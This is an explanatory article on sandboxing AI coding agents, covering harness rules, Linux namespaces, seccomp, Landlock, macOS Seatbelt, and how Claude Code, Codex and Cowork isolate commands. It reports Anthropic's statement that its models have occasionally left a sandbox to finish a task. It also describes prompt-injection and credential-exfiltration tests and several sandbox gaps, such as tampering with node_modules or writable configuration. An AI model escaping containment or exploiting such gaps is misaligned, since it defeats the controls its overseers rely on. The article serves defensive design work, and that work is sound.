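# Sandboxing AI agents: operating-system isolation and application-level limits

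## Two places to limit an agent: the process and the tool call

In an AI agent, ordinary software runs a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model proposes. People use agents to write code, run programs and work in online services such as calendars, databases and bug trackers. An agent with this access can also delete files or send private data to the wrong place. One response is sandboxing, which puts the agent, or the part of it that runs commands, in an environment that limits what it can reach. Something outside the agent enforces these limits.

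Designers can limit an agent in two places. The operating system controls which files, network connections and devices a running program may use. The application around the model controls which actions the model may request, and with what details. A limit in one place often can't prevent harm that a limit in the other could.

### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software that runs the loop is called the harness. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* also uses this word for the software beneath the company's coding agent.

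The loop starts when the harness receives an event, such as a message from a user or a scheduled trigger. The harness builds a list of messages from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, any stored memory and the user's request, and sends the list to the model. The model returns text. If the text contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the list and sends the list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

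The model only produces text, and the harness can examine that text before acting on it, for example by opening a file or a network connection. The weak point is the message list, which holds tool results alongside the user's instructions, so text in a web page or source file that the agent reads may lead the model to follow someone else's instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents that run on users' own machines, and all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way.

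Some tools are functions inside the harness, such as reading a file or running a shell command. Others come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. According to the protocol's documentation, the application opens a separate connection to each server. A local server usually communicates with it through standard input and output, the text channels that every program has, while a remote server uses HTTP. A local server is a separate program on the machine, with its own access to files and the network. A remote server runs on someone else's computer, where no local sandbox can restrict it.

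### Processes, the kernel and system calls

A process is a running program. The operating system gives each process its own memory, which other processes cannot ordinarily read, and tracks the files and connections the process has open. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, memory, processes and devices. To open a file, contact another computer or start another program, a process must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. Pirch and colleagues give the example of the "read" call, which handles almost every attempt to read stored data on Unix-like systems.

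Because processes depend on the kernel in this way, the kernel is a good place to restrict what they do. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes how the operating system authorises requests from processes to perform operations on objects such as files and network sockets. These checks apply whatever language a program is written in, and whether a person or a model wrote it. Kernel restrictions can also extend to every process that the restricted one starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a post about the AI company's coding agent Claude Code, describes using mechanisms built into Linux and macOS to limit file and network access for any script or program a command launches.

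### Opening an issue, step by step

Suppose a small company runs a maintenance agent that reads its code repository, runs the tests and, when a test fails, opens an issue (a bug report) on the company's project tracker. The tracker's interface can also delete issues and export private projects, which the agent has no reason to do. The agent connects to the tracker through a local MCP server, which runs inside the sandbox and holds the access token. A test has just failed.

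1. The model writes a tool call naming the function `create_issue`, with a project, a title and a description. So far only text exists. Training may have made a harmful call unlikely, but nothing has enforced anything.
2. The harness compares the call with its rules. It can refuse because the tool is not on the permitted list, because the project is the wrong one, or because the description appears to contain a password. It can also stop and ask a person. Rules of this kind are application-level limits.
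3. The harness passes the call to the MCP server by writing to a pipe, a channel between two processes. The write is a system call. The kernel could block the pipe altogether, but it carries the bytes without interpreting them.
4. The MCP server can check the arguments again and refuse. If it accepts them, it builds a web request and attaches the token. A server made for this agent alone could simply leave out the functions for deleting and exporting.
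5. The server asks the kernel for a network socket and a connection. The kernel can refuse if the sandbox permits no network access, or it can permit a connection only to a proxy outside the sandbox, which accepts or rejects each destination.
6. The server encrypts the request and asks the kernel to send it. The kernel could stop this call too, though it has little to go on: creating an issue, deleting one and exporting a project all produce encrypted bytes bound for the same address.
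7. The tracker checks the token and can refuse if the token lacks the necessary permission. Its answer travels back to the harness, which adds it to the message list.

Suppose the model had asked to delete an issue instead. The system calls in steps 3, 5 and 6 would look much the same, so a kernel that lets the agent reach the tracker to file issues also lets it reach the tracker to delete them. Only the harness, the MCP server or the tracker can distinguish the two requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper, calls this mismatch between a policy and the layer that enforces it a semantic gap.

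Running the tests poses the opposite problem. The model makes one tool call and the harness approves one command, but that command may start dozens of processes, each able to read files and open network connections without another tool call. If test code reads a file of passwords, the harness has no record of it, but the kernel handles the request to open the file and can deny it.

### Principles from the 1970s

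These problems predate language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. A cautious customer, he wrote, would grant access only to the items the program needs as input or output. The program could still leak data, and leaks are hard to notice because they generally leave no sign, whereas a program that works badly produces bad results. Lampson listed channels through which data might escape, including files, messages to other processes, and the bill for the service, which the owner must receive and which can carry hidden information. Issues are a similar channel for the maintenance agent, because an agent with permission to open an issue can also write a secret into it.

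Lampson considered forbidding a confined program to call any other program, but rejected the rule as impractical because every program depends on the operating system's supervisor. He proposed instead that a confined program may call another only if the other program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. Security engineers now use the term trusted computing base for the components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the trusted computing base includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the component that applies it. The model is outside, and the security argument does not depend on how it behaves. Tools are generally outside too, except for any part that enforces the policy. In the example, if old issues are protected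 only because the MCP server lacks a delete function, the server belongs to the trusted computing base and needs the same scrutiny as its other components.

The component that applies the policy is the reference monitor. Anderson (1972) described it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the United States Air Force a year before Lampson's note. It checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what is authorised. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with it, that it always runs, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely. He judged one commercial operating system of the time, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, far too large to meet the last requirement.

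A harness can act as a reference monitor for tool calls, but it has difficulty meeting Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamperproof. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user, the harness to a kernel and tools to system calls. But hardware protects a real kernel from the processes it governs. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed input, so an attacker who took over one could interfere with the other.

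Complete mediation, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975; excerpted in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017), requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. The maintenance agent violates this principle if its shell tool can contact the tracker directly, because shell commands bypass the harness's rules for `create_issue`. One remedy is to deny the shell any network route to the tracker, so that a limit on the process protects the limit on the tool call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a reference monitor to consist of several checkpoints, such as network proxies and tool gateways, provided that together they cover every security-relevant action before it happens and nothing can bypass them.

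Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the system may keep using that result after the permission behind it has ended. An "always allow" button stores an earlier approval for reuse in the same way.

Least privilege means that every program and every user has only the privileges the job requires. The maintenance agent needs only to read the repository, run the tests and create issues in one project. Its job is fixed, so someone can list these privileges in advance. That is harder for a general-purpose assistant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can request permissions to match, while an agent's needs depend on what the user types and may change halfway through a task.

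Saltzer and Schroeder also advised basing access on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually blocks something useful, so somebody soon complains, while an omission from a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed for a long time. The maintenance agent's rules should therefore list `create_issue` as permitted rather than `delete_issue` as forbidden. Otherwise, the agent will be able to call the next destructive function as soon as the tracker's vendor adds it.

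### Four meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" causes confusion in this field, because people from different backgrounds use it for different things.

- In the older security literature it is an unforgeable token of authority. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes a ticket that proves, when a program presents it, that the holder may access the object it names.
- On Linux it is a privilege flag attached to a process. Each flag grants one part of the administrator's power, such as changing network settings, without granting the rest.
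- In agent software it is often a declared permission, which a tool lists in a manifest, a machine-readable statement of what it needs. Pirch and colleagues describe one agent, IronClaw, whose "capability system" consists of four broad permissions for sandboxed tools.
- In discussions of AI models it is something a model is able to do, such as finding a bug in unfamiliar code.

The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), uses "capabilities" in a narrower technical sense, to mean the protocol features that a client or server supports, such as tools or prompt templates. A server that announces the "tools" capability is stating that it offers tools, which does not give an agent permission to use them.

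The differences matter in a design review. An engineer may correctly report that a container has dropped all its Linux capabilities, even though the issue-tracker token inside it can still delete every issue.

### Where harm comes from, and why to enforce limits

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, divides the security risks of agents into three. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. For example, an employee might tell the maintenance agent to tidy up the tracker and lose a year of records. In model misbehaviour, the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions, and that its own models have occasionally left a sandbox to finish a task. Outside attack covers prompt injection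 as well as conventional attacks on the software around the model. An attacker might plant a comment in the repository that tells the agent to export a private project. A harness that offers no way to delete or export, backed by a token without those permissions, prevents both actions whichever of the three risks is involved, and nobody has to identify the risk first.

Approval prompts are an alternative, and Claude Code began with them. It could read files freely but asked the user before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. Anthropic says that users paid less attention as prompts accumulated, and that the problem appeared within weeks. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, and Anthropic does not say how many of the approved requests were harmful.

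Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox in which most commands run without a permission prompt, and prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic first reported this figure in an October 2025 post and based it on internal usage, so it may not hold for other companies' work. It also doesn't measure how many accidents were avoided. Still, a person who gets about a sixth as many prompts is more likely to read each one.

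Another option is to train the model to resist attacks. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone can produce a rise of that size, since 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would succeed at least once in about 9.5% of cases. The 100-attempt figure is therefore more useful for an agent that reads text from strangers all day.

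Some attacks also look like ordinary work. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and the agent sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a second model judges commands in place of the user, also misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted, while blocking about 0.4% of harmless commands.

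All these figures come from Anthropic and concern its own products, and the benchmark result describes one model at one date. They support the modest conclusion that approval prompts and training both reduce harm, but neither prevents all of it. A correctly built rule in the kernel or the harness gives the same answer however many times the agent tries, and however persuasive the text that led to the request. But the rule may still allow harmful actions if its contents are wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats verifying that a policy captures its writers' intent as an open research problem. For example, a rule that lets the maintenance agent call any function on the tracker will let it delete issues every time.

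## Restricting files, system calls and resources through the kernel

No operating system has a single setting that sandboxes a program. Linux has several mechanisms, and a sandbox for an agent's commands combines some of them. On macOS, one mechanism handles both files and network connections. On Windows, OpenAI's engineers had to build a sandbox from parts meant for other purposes. Each mechanism makes one kind of decision based on limited information, so a designer needs to know what each one does not check.

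### Namespaces and control groups

A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine normally shares. In a new mount namespace, the program that sets up the sandbox can build a directory tree with, for example, a read-only repository, an empty `/tmp` and no home directory. A process inside can't open a file that is missing from this tree, even if the file's permissions would allow it.

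Other namespaces work on the same principle. A PID namespace hides processes outside the sandbox, so processes inside cannot inspect or stop them. A network namespace starts with no connection except to itself. A user namespace gives a process administrator-like powers over the sandbox but not over the machine, which lets an ordinary user create the other namespaces.

Namespaces control which system resources a process can see. They do not restrict what the process does with those resources, or its use of files that its parent opened beforehand and passed on. They also do not limit how much memory or processor time it uses. Control groups set those limits by counting the resources a set of processes uses and capping the total. The kernel makes a group wait when it has used its share of processor time, and refuses to start another process when the group has reached its process limit. If a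 group reaches its memory limit and the kernel cannot recover any memory, the kernel kills a process in the group.

Control groups don't restrict which files a process opens or which computers it contacts. They can limit the speed of disk traffic but not how much disk space files use, so keeping a test from filling the disk requires a different limit, such as a fixed-size filesystem.

### Dropped privileges

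Linux has about 40 privilege flags called capabilities, and a sandbox drops them before it starts a command. It also sets an option called "no new privileges", which prevents the command from regaining them by running a program such as `sudo`.

The kernel checks the flags only for privileged operations, such as loading a driver. A process needs no privilege to read or delete its own user's files, so even with no flags set it can erase the user's repository or read the private keys used to log in to other machines.

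### A seccomp filter, step by step

Seccomp limits which system calls a process may make. Andrea Arcangeli devised it in 2005 so that people could run strangers' calculations on their computers. The original version allowed only four calls, which was enough for arithmetic but too few to run a test suite. Later versions of Linux accept a filter, a small program that the kernel runs at the start of every system call.

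1. Before the test command starts, the program that sets up the sandbox turns on "no new privileges" and loads the filter.
2. The test makes the system call `openat`. The kernel receives a number that identifies the call, which is 257 on 64-bit Intel and AMD machines, and the call's arguments. These are a starting directory, the memory address where the text of the path begins, a set of flags for reading or writing, and the permissions for any new file.
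3. The kernel runs the filter on a short record that contains the call number, the type of processor, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six raw arguments. A careful filter checks the processor type, because number 257 means something else on other machines.
4. The filter returns a verdict. It can allow the call, allow it and log it, make it fail with a chosen error, send the process a signal, refer the call to a supervising program, or kill the thread or the whole process. If a process has several filters, the kernel runs all of them and applies the strictest verdict.
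5. If the test starts another process, that process inherits the filter and keeps it when it switches to a different program. A process can add filters but never remove one.

The filter in this example can't detect that the file contains passwords, because it has the address of the path but can't read the path stored there. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents this as a deliberate restriction. If the filter could read the path, another thread could change it after the filter had approved it and before the kernel used it, a weakness common in older tools that intercepted system calls. Even an unchanged path would not be enough to identify the file, since it might be relative or lead through a symbolic link, a name that redirects to another file.

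A filter can refuse every attempt to open a file for writing, because the flags are plain numbers, but it can't permit writing only in `/tmp`, because the path is stored in memory that the filter can't read. Similarly, it can forbid internet sockets altogether but can't permit a single destination, because the address passed to `connect` is also stored in memory. Rules about paths need mounts or one of the file mechanisms below.

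The newer call `openat2` keeps its flags in memory too, so a filter has to accept or refuse the whole call. The Linux feature io_uring lets a program queue file and network operations without a separate system call for each one, so the filter never examines them. Strict filters block processes from setting up io_uring.

The Linux kernel documentation describes system-call filtering as a tool for people who build sandboxes and says that it "isn't a sandbox" itself. Filtering reduces the amount of kernel code that a hostile program can reach, which is valuable because every process on the machine, including those inside a container, depends on the same kernel.

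### Landlock, mandatory access control and Seatbelt

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13 in 2021, lets an ordinary process restrict its own access to files. The process names directories and lists what it may do beneath each one, such as reading, writing or deleting. The kernel checks these rules after working out which file a path refers to, so a process can't use a symbolic link to bypass them. Vaughan (2026), in the independent blog post *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, notes that Landlock needs no new namespaces and calls it lighter but less comprehensive than bubblewrap, a tool that relies on namespaces.

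Landlock rules can only grant access, so they can't make an exception inside a directory they have made accessible. This matters for coding agents because, if the workspace is writable, Landlock has no simple way to keep its `.git` directory read-only. A mount namespace can do this easily by placing a read-only mount over `.git`. Landlock's network rules cover TCP connections by port number and don't distinguish one destination from another.

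Under mandatory access control, an administrator writes a policy that applies regardless of the permissions a file's owner has set. Two well-known Linux systems of this kind are SELinux, which compares a label on the process with a label on the file, and AppArmor, which attaches a list of permitted paths to a program. Both suit a service that does the same job every day better than they suit a coding agent, because the agent may work on a different project every hour and somebody with administrator rights has to load each policy change.

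Mandatory access control can also interfere with other sandboxes. On Ubuntu 24.04, the default AppArmor policy stops bubblewrap from creating the user namespaces it needs. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, gives an AppArmor profile that lifts the restriction for bubblewrap alone. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the equivalent page for Codex, recommends installing the distribution's own bubblewrap package, and also gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic's profile is the better choice where it works, because it is the narrower change.

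Seatbelt is the sandbox built into macOS. Its rules come from a profile, a text file that covers operations such as reading files, writing files and opening network connections. The kernel applies these rules to a process and its children. Rules can name specific paths, so a profile can permit a directory but block a path inside it. According to *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex writes a new profile from its current policy and starts the command through Apple's `sandbox-exec` program. Seatbelt does not cap memory or processor time. Apple's manual has marked `sandbox-exec` as deprecated for years, but Claude Code and Codex depend on Seatbelt.

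### Claude Code's sandboxed shell

The sandbox that cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap is a small program that creates namespaces, arranges the mounts and starts a command inside them. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the directory where the user started Claude Code and its subdirectories. It can read the whole computer except certain denied directories. Its network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox.

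As of May 2026, these limits covered only shell commands and the processes they start. The harness applies separate permission rules to Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files. When the model controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop. MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, though Anthropic offers the sandbox as a separate program that can wrap them.

Because of this split, the agent can reach the same file through a shell command or a built-in tool. In the sandbox's "auto-allow" mode, a shell command can change a project file without a prompt even when the editing tool would require one. To protect secrets, a deny rule for the built-in Read tool is safer than the sandbox's `denyRead` setting, which Anthropic describes as a block on subprocesses. Claude Code also adds Read deny rules to the sandbox's configuration, so they cover both routes.

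Settings also determine whether commands run in the sandbox at all. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code refuse instead. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, which requires the user's permission. An administrator can disable this option. Some tools, such as the container manager Docker, are incompatible with the sandbox, and Anthropic suggests adding Docker to a list of excluded commands.

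These choices make sense when a developer is present to read the warning and answer the question. For an unattended agent such as the maintenance agent, a missing sandbox should stop the run, and the agent should not be able to run commands outside the sandbox.

### The defaults in Codex

Codex also restricts commands in the user's own environment instead of moving them to a container or virtual machine. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) explains that many developers have customized their laptops over time, and that copying such a setup into a container can take a lot of work. The page gives a reason for each default in the standard profile, `:workspace`.

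- **Commands can write inside the workspace.** Codex can then edit source code without asking about every change.
- **Some directories in the workspace stay read-only, including `.git` and `.codex`.** Otherwise a command could change Codex's own settings, or add a Git hook, which is a script that Git runs automatically at moments such as a commit.
- **Commands can read most of the disk, as far as the user's own permissions allow.** Compilers and build tools need libraries and settings from outside the repository. OpenAI acknowledges the cost, which is that files containing passwords or access keys may be readable too.
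- **The network is off.** A command cannot directly upload what it has read. It can't download a missing package either, so that needs extra access.

Broad read access is easier to accept because the network is off, and a user who turns the network on should reconsider it. Anthropic likewise warns that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the user's login keys, and that without file limits, it could alter the system to gain network access.

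Codex has changed how it enforces file rules on Linux. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that it used Landlock for files and a seccomp filter to block the network. By May 2026, according to Vaughan, it mainly used bubblewrap, with Landlock as a fallback. The new version mounts the whole disk read-only, adds the workspace as writable, and then mounts `.git` and `.codex` read-only again on top. It always uses bubblewrap for policies with such exceptions. Vaughan also writes that Codex falls back to Landlock on kernels older than 5.13, but those kernels don't have Landlock, so an administrator with such a machine should not count on a fallback.

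OpenAI's *Permissions* describes how users can replace the defaults with their own profile. Each rule sets a path to `read`, `write` or `deny`. A rule for a more specific path overrides a rule for a broader one. If two rules name the same path, `deny` overrides `write`, and `write` overrides `read`. A profile can therefore make the workspace writable, keep one directory in it read-only, and deny every file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers often store passwords. It can also replace the broad read access with `:minimal`, a short list of system paths that common tools need.

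On Linux and Windows, Codex applies patterns such as `*.env` by searching for matching files before the sandbox starts and blocking the ones it finds. A setting can limit how deep it searches. A matching file that appears later, or lies below that depth, may not be blocked, so an exact path is more dependable for a secret in a known place.

The settings in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* loosen the sandbox's file restrictions by making the whole `~/development` directory writable, while still preventing employees from turning the sandbox off. A developer with many projects sees far fewer approval prompts as a result, but a command that Codex runs for one project can change the others.

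### Codex on Windows

Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows has no ready-made sandbox that suits a coding agent. Wiesen considered three built-in features. AppContainer isolates programs well, but it suits only programs whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent runs whatever tools the task requires. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, which would have cut the agent off from the user's real files and tools, and the Home edition doesn't include it. Integrity levels prevent less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. To use them, OpenAI would have had to mark the user's workspace as less trusted, which would have let every untrusted process on the machine write to it.

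OpenAI instead used Windows file permissions, which list the identities that may read or change each file. Codex creates an identity called `sandbox-write` that belongs to no real person, lets it write to the workspace, and denies it write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. It then starts each command with a "write-restricted token", a record of identity that makes Windows check every write twice. Both the user running the command and at least one identity on a short list in the token must have permission.

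Besides `sandbox-write`, the list contains the current login session and the built-in group Everyone. Folders that Everyone can change therefore remain writable from inside the sandbox, and a reviewer should search the machine for them. The second check applies only to writes, so it does not prevent secrets from being read.

Network access was harder to restrict. The first version set environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address, and put dummy versions of some network programs ahead of the real ones in the command search path. This stopped ordinary tools, but any program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and judged it too weak even for non-malicious software, some of which ignores such variables.

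Windows Firewall can block network access, but its rules apply to a user or a program and cannot target processes with a particular restricted token. Blocking the user would have cut off the developer, and blocking Python would have cut off every Python program. OpenAI therefore created two extra user accounts on the machine. Commands that are not allowed network access run as `CodexSandboxOffline`, and the firewall blocks all outgoing connections from that account.

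An administrator has to approve the setup of the new accounts, and Codex needs an additional program to start commands under them. Windows users normally cannot read each other's personal folders, so separate accounts would have protected many secrets by default. OpenAI gave up that protection to keep developers' tools working, by having the setup grant the sandbox accounts read access to the developer's folder.

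### A policy for the maintenance agent

The maintenance agent has a narrower job than Claude Code or Codex, so its policy can be stricter. It reads code and runs tests but never edits anything, so the repository can be read-only. Its MCP server needs a connection to the tracker but its tests don't, so the test command gets separate rules. The figures below are invented. An engineer would measure a few normal test runs and set the real limits somewhat above what they used.

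| Resource | What the test command may do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `/work/repo` | Read | Read-only mount |
| `/work/repo/.env` | Nothing; the file appears empty | Empty file mounted on top |
| `/usr` and a few files in `/etc` | Read, and run programs | Read-only mounts |
| `/tmp` | Read and write up to 512 MB | Private filesystem in memory |
| Home directory, harness settings, logs | Nothing | Absent from the mount namespace |
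| Harness and MCP server processes | Nothing | PID namespace |
| Network | Connect to processes in the same sandbox | Network namespace |
| Memory | Use 4 GB, including files in `/tmp` | Control group |
| Processor | Use two cores | Control group |
| Processes | Run 256 at once | Control group |
| Time | Run for 10 minutes | Harness, which then kills the whole group |

The limits in the last rows require setup outside either product's sandbox settings. Claude Code's settings and Codex's permission profiles control access to files and the network, so an operator who wants to limit memory or processes has to run the command in a control group.

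Once the harness has approved the test command, a run under this policy might go as follows.

1. The harness creates the control group and starts bubblewrap inside it. Bubblewrap creates the namespaces, attaches the paths in the table, drops all Linux privileges, loads a seccomp filter and starts the test program. The filter has to come last because it forbids further mounts.
2. The test program opens the source files. The filter allows the call, the files exist in the directory tree, and the kernel opens them for reading.
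3. The program tries to save a cache beside the source files, and the kernel returns a "read-only file system" error. An engineer setting up the policy should direct the cache to `/tmp` rather than make the repository writable.
4. The program starts eight worker processes and a small database. They all inherit the same namespaces, filter and control group. The workers can reach the database because it is in the same network namespace.
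5. One test tries to contact a server on the internet. There is no route out, so the connection fails.
6. A package that the tests depend on looks for login keys in the home directory. The directory does not exist here, and the package finds nothing.
7. A faulty test keeps requesting memory. At 4 GB the kernel kills a process in the group, while the other programs on the machine keep the memory they have.
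8. The test program prints its results, which the harness collects. The harness kills any remaining processes, and the contents of `/tmp` disappear with the sandbox.

When the sandbox stops a test, as in steps 5 and 7, the agent may mistake the failure for a bug and open an issue about it. Codex checks a failed command's exit code and error messages for signs that the sandbox blocked it. If it finds any, it asks the user to approve a retry with wider access, as Vaughan describes. The maintenance agent has no user present, so its harness should label the failure as a sandbox refusal and leave the policy unchanged. An engineer can decide later whether the test needs more access.

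### Faults a reviewer looks for

**Readable secrets.** The standard settings of both products leave much of the disk readable, so a reviewer should list the secrets that a command could open. Login keys in `~/.ssh` are the obvious example. GitLab, a code-hosting company that runs its agents in Anthropic's sandbox, blocks reads of that directory. It is easier to miss the credentials that cloud tools keep in the home directory, or the access token that a repository's `.git/config` sometimes contains in a URL. Environment variables can also contain secrets, and file rules don't cover them.

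Turning off the network reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the harness still receives each command's output and sends it to the model. If a test prints a password, the maintenance agent could copy it into an issue through a connection the policy permits. The network block can prevent only direct uploads, which is all OpenAI claims for it. The reliable fix is to keep the secret out of the sandbox's directory tree.

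**Writable configuration.** A sandboxed command should not be able to change the rules for the next one. The files to protect include the harness's settings, the sandbox policy, and the scripts that a shell runs when it starts, such as `.bashrc`. Anthropic also warns about directories on the system's search path, where the shell looks for programs, because a command that can write there can replace a program that someone else will run later. Codex looks on this path for bubblewrap, the program that builds its sandbox, so the warning applies to bubblewrap too.

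When settings come from several places, a reviewer should also check the combined result, not only the administrator's file. For example, Claude Code combines the lists of writable paths from the administrator, the user and the project, so a settings file in the repository can add to what the administrator allowed.

A path that needs protection might also not exist yet. If a project has no `.codex` directory, there is nothing to mount read-only, and a command could create the directory and add its own settings. Codex on Linux prevents this by mounting an empty device over the missing path. Anyone who writes mount rules by hand should test this case.

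The sandbox restricts a command only while it runs, so a program outside the sandbox may later run a file that the command changed. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a code formatter. Many projects keep a copy in the `node_modules` directory, which is inside the writable workspace. An agent could change that copy, and if the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the altered code would run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Git would probably not show the change, because most projects configure it to ignore `node_modules`.

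Every step in this example obeys the policy, so the policy has to change, and stricter enforcement would not help. Dependencies can be read-only while the agent works, with a separate step to install them. A build server can start from a fresh copy of the reviewed source code and ignore everything else in the workspace. The maintenance agent avoids the problem because none of the files its tests write remain after the run.

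Sandboxing can't remove all the risk from an agent that writes software, since people will eventually run its code outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on the model's training to address this remaining risk. Human review before then adds a further check, as long as it includes the files that Git ignores.

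## Choosing what to isolate, and between containers and virtual machines

The policy for the maintenance agent's tests uses bubblewrap to confine one command. An operator could instead confine each tool server or the whole agent, and could use a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. A program in bubblewrap or a container still makes system calls to the host machine's kernel, while a program in a virtual machine calls a separate kernel. Deciding what to confine is separate from deciding how strong a barrier to use, and a strong barrier achieves little if it surrounds the wrong part of the agent.

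### Commands, tool servers or the whole agent

Claude Code sandboxes individual commands, while its harness runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Commands start quickly, and the developer's own tools keep working. Anthropic acknowledges that injected text or a careless approval can lead the harness to run a command without the sandbox.

Docker Sandboxes, a product from the container software company Docker, runs the whole coding agent in a small virtual machine on the developer's computer. In Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), an outside expert whom the company calls a Docker Captain describes his alarm at finding that the agent had administrator rights inside the virtual machine. He came to accept the design because the agent needs those rights to install packages and build containers, and the virtual machine keeps most of the consequences away from the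 laptop.

The drawback is that everything inside the boundary is exposed to everything else there. If the harness and the commands share a virtual machine, a command with administrator rights can change the harness, its rules for tool calls and its logs. The harness then fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof.

A finer division gives each component its own sandbox. Perot and Chen (2026) took this to an extreme in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, published on the website of gVisor, a sandbox described below. They ran three agents in separate sandboxes and put one agent's browser, web crawler and code runner in further sandboxes. A web page that takes over the browser then doesn't automatically gain access to the agent's files. Perot and Chen concede that the setup makes practical sense only as a demonstration. The components also need connections to work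 together, and an attacker can use them. For example, the agent sends code to the code runner through a shared socket, so anyone who controls the agent also controls what runs there.

Some operators instead put several agents in one environment. In August 2026, Amazon Web Services added servers that run multiple agents in shared sessions of up to 14 days. Tarre (2026), in *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*, notes that the company already had a service that runs agents in small virtual machines for up to eight hours, which remains available. Sharing an environment is reasonable for agents that already work on the same data with the same permissions, but it is a poor choice for agents that serve different customers.

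The maintenance agent's tests need the tightest sandbox because they run code that anyone with access to the repository may have changed. The MCP server holds an access token, so it needs a separate sandbox that the tests can't reach. The harness runs outside both sandboxes.

### How Claude Cowork's boundary moved

Anthropic built Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, for people who mostly can't read shell commands. Asking these users to approve commands would protect them very little, so the company chose a boundary that is always on. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, using the hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines) that Apple and Microsoft supply with their systems. The virtual machine had its own Linux kernel, files and processes. It could access only two parts of the user's computer, a folder the user had selected and the `.claude`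 folder, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine.

The agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, as an ordinary Linux user. No program outside could exempt a command from the sandbox, so this design avoided the weakness in Claude Code. Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms in it. Two operate from outside the guest (the system inside the virtual machine) and would still work if an agent gained administrator rights there. The other four depend on the guest's kernel, and the company kept them minimal.

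This version was unreliable because any fault that stopped the virtual machine from starting also stopped the loop, so the agent couldn't respond. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host, the user's own system, and left code execution in the virtual machine. The agent can now answer the user and help diagnose the fault even when the virtual machine won't start. The company says the move had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections the agent's code can use.

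That argument covers the code but not the loop. The loop handles files, web pages and tool results, any of which may contain hostile text, and it now does so outside the virtual machine. A bug in that handling could now expose the whole computer rather than mainly the selected folder. The protection also depends on the loop sending every command to the virtual machine, so a reviewer has to check that it does. Moving the loop outside also improves security in one way, because code in the virtual machine can no longer tamper with the loop, even with administrator rights there, which makes rules on tool calls safer.

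Google made a similar split in Agent Compute Engine, a cloud service it described on 22 October 2026. According to menow.fr's *Google explique comment il donne un ordinateur isolé à chaque agent IA*, one system calls the model and organises the work, while a small virtual machine runs the commands. The split also saves money, since the service can suspend an idle virtual machine and resume it later with its files and memory intact.

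Anthropic also moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine and onto the host. Inside the virtual machine, the servers were harder to audit, and updates to the machine could break the software they relied on. Some could not work there at all because they needed to reach local programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats the servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

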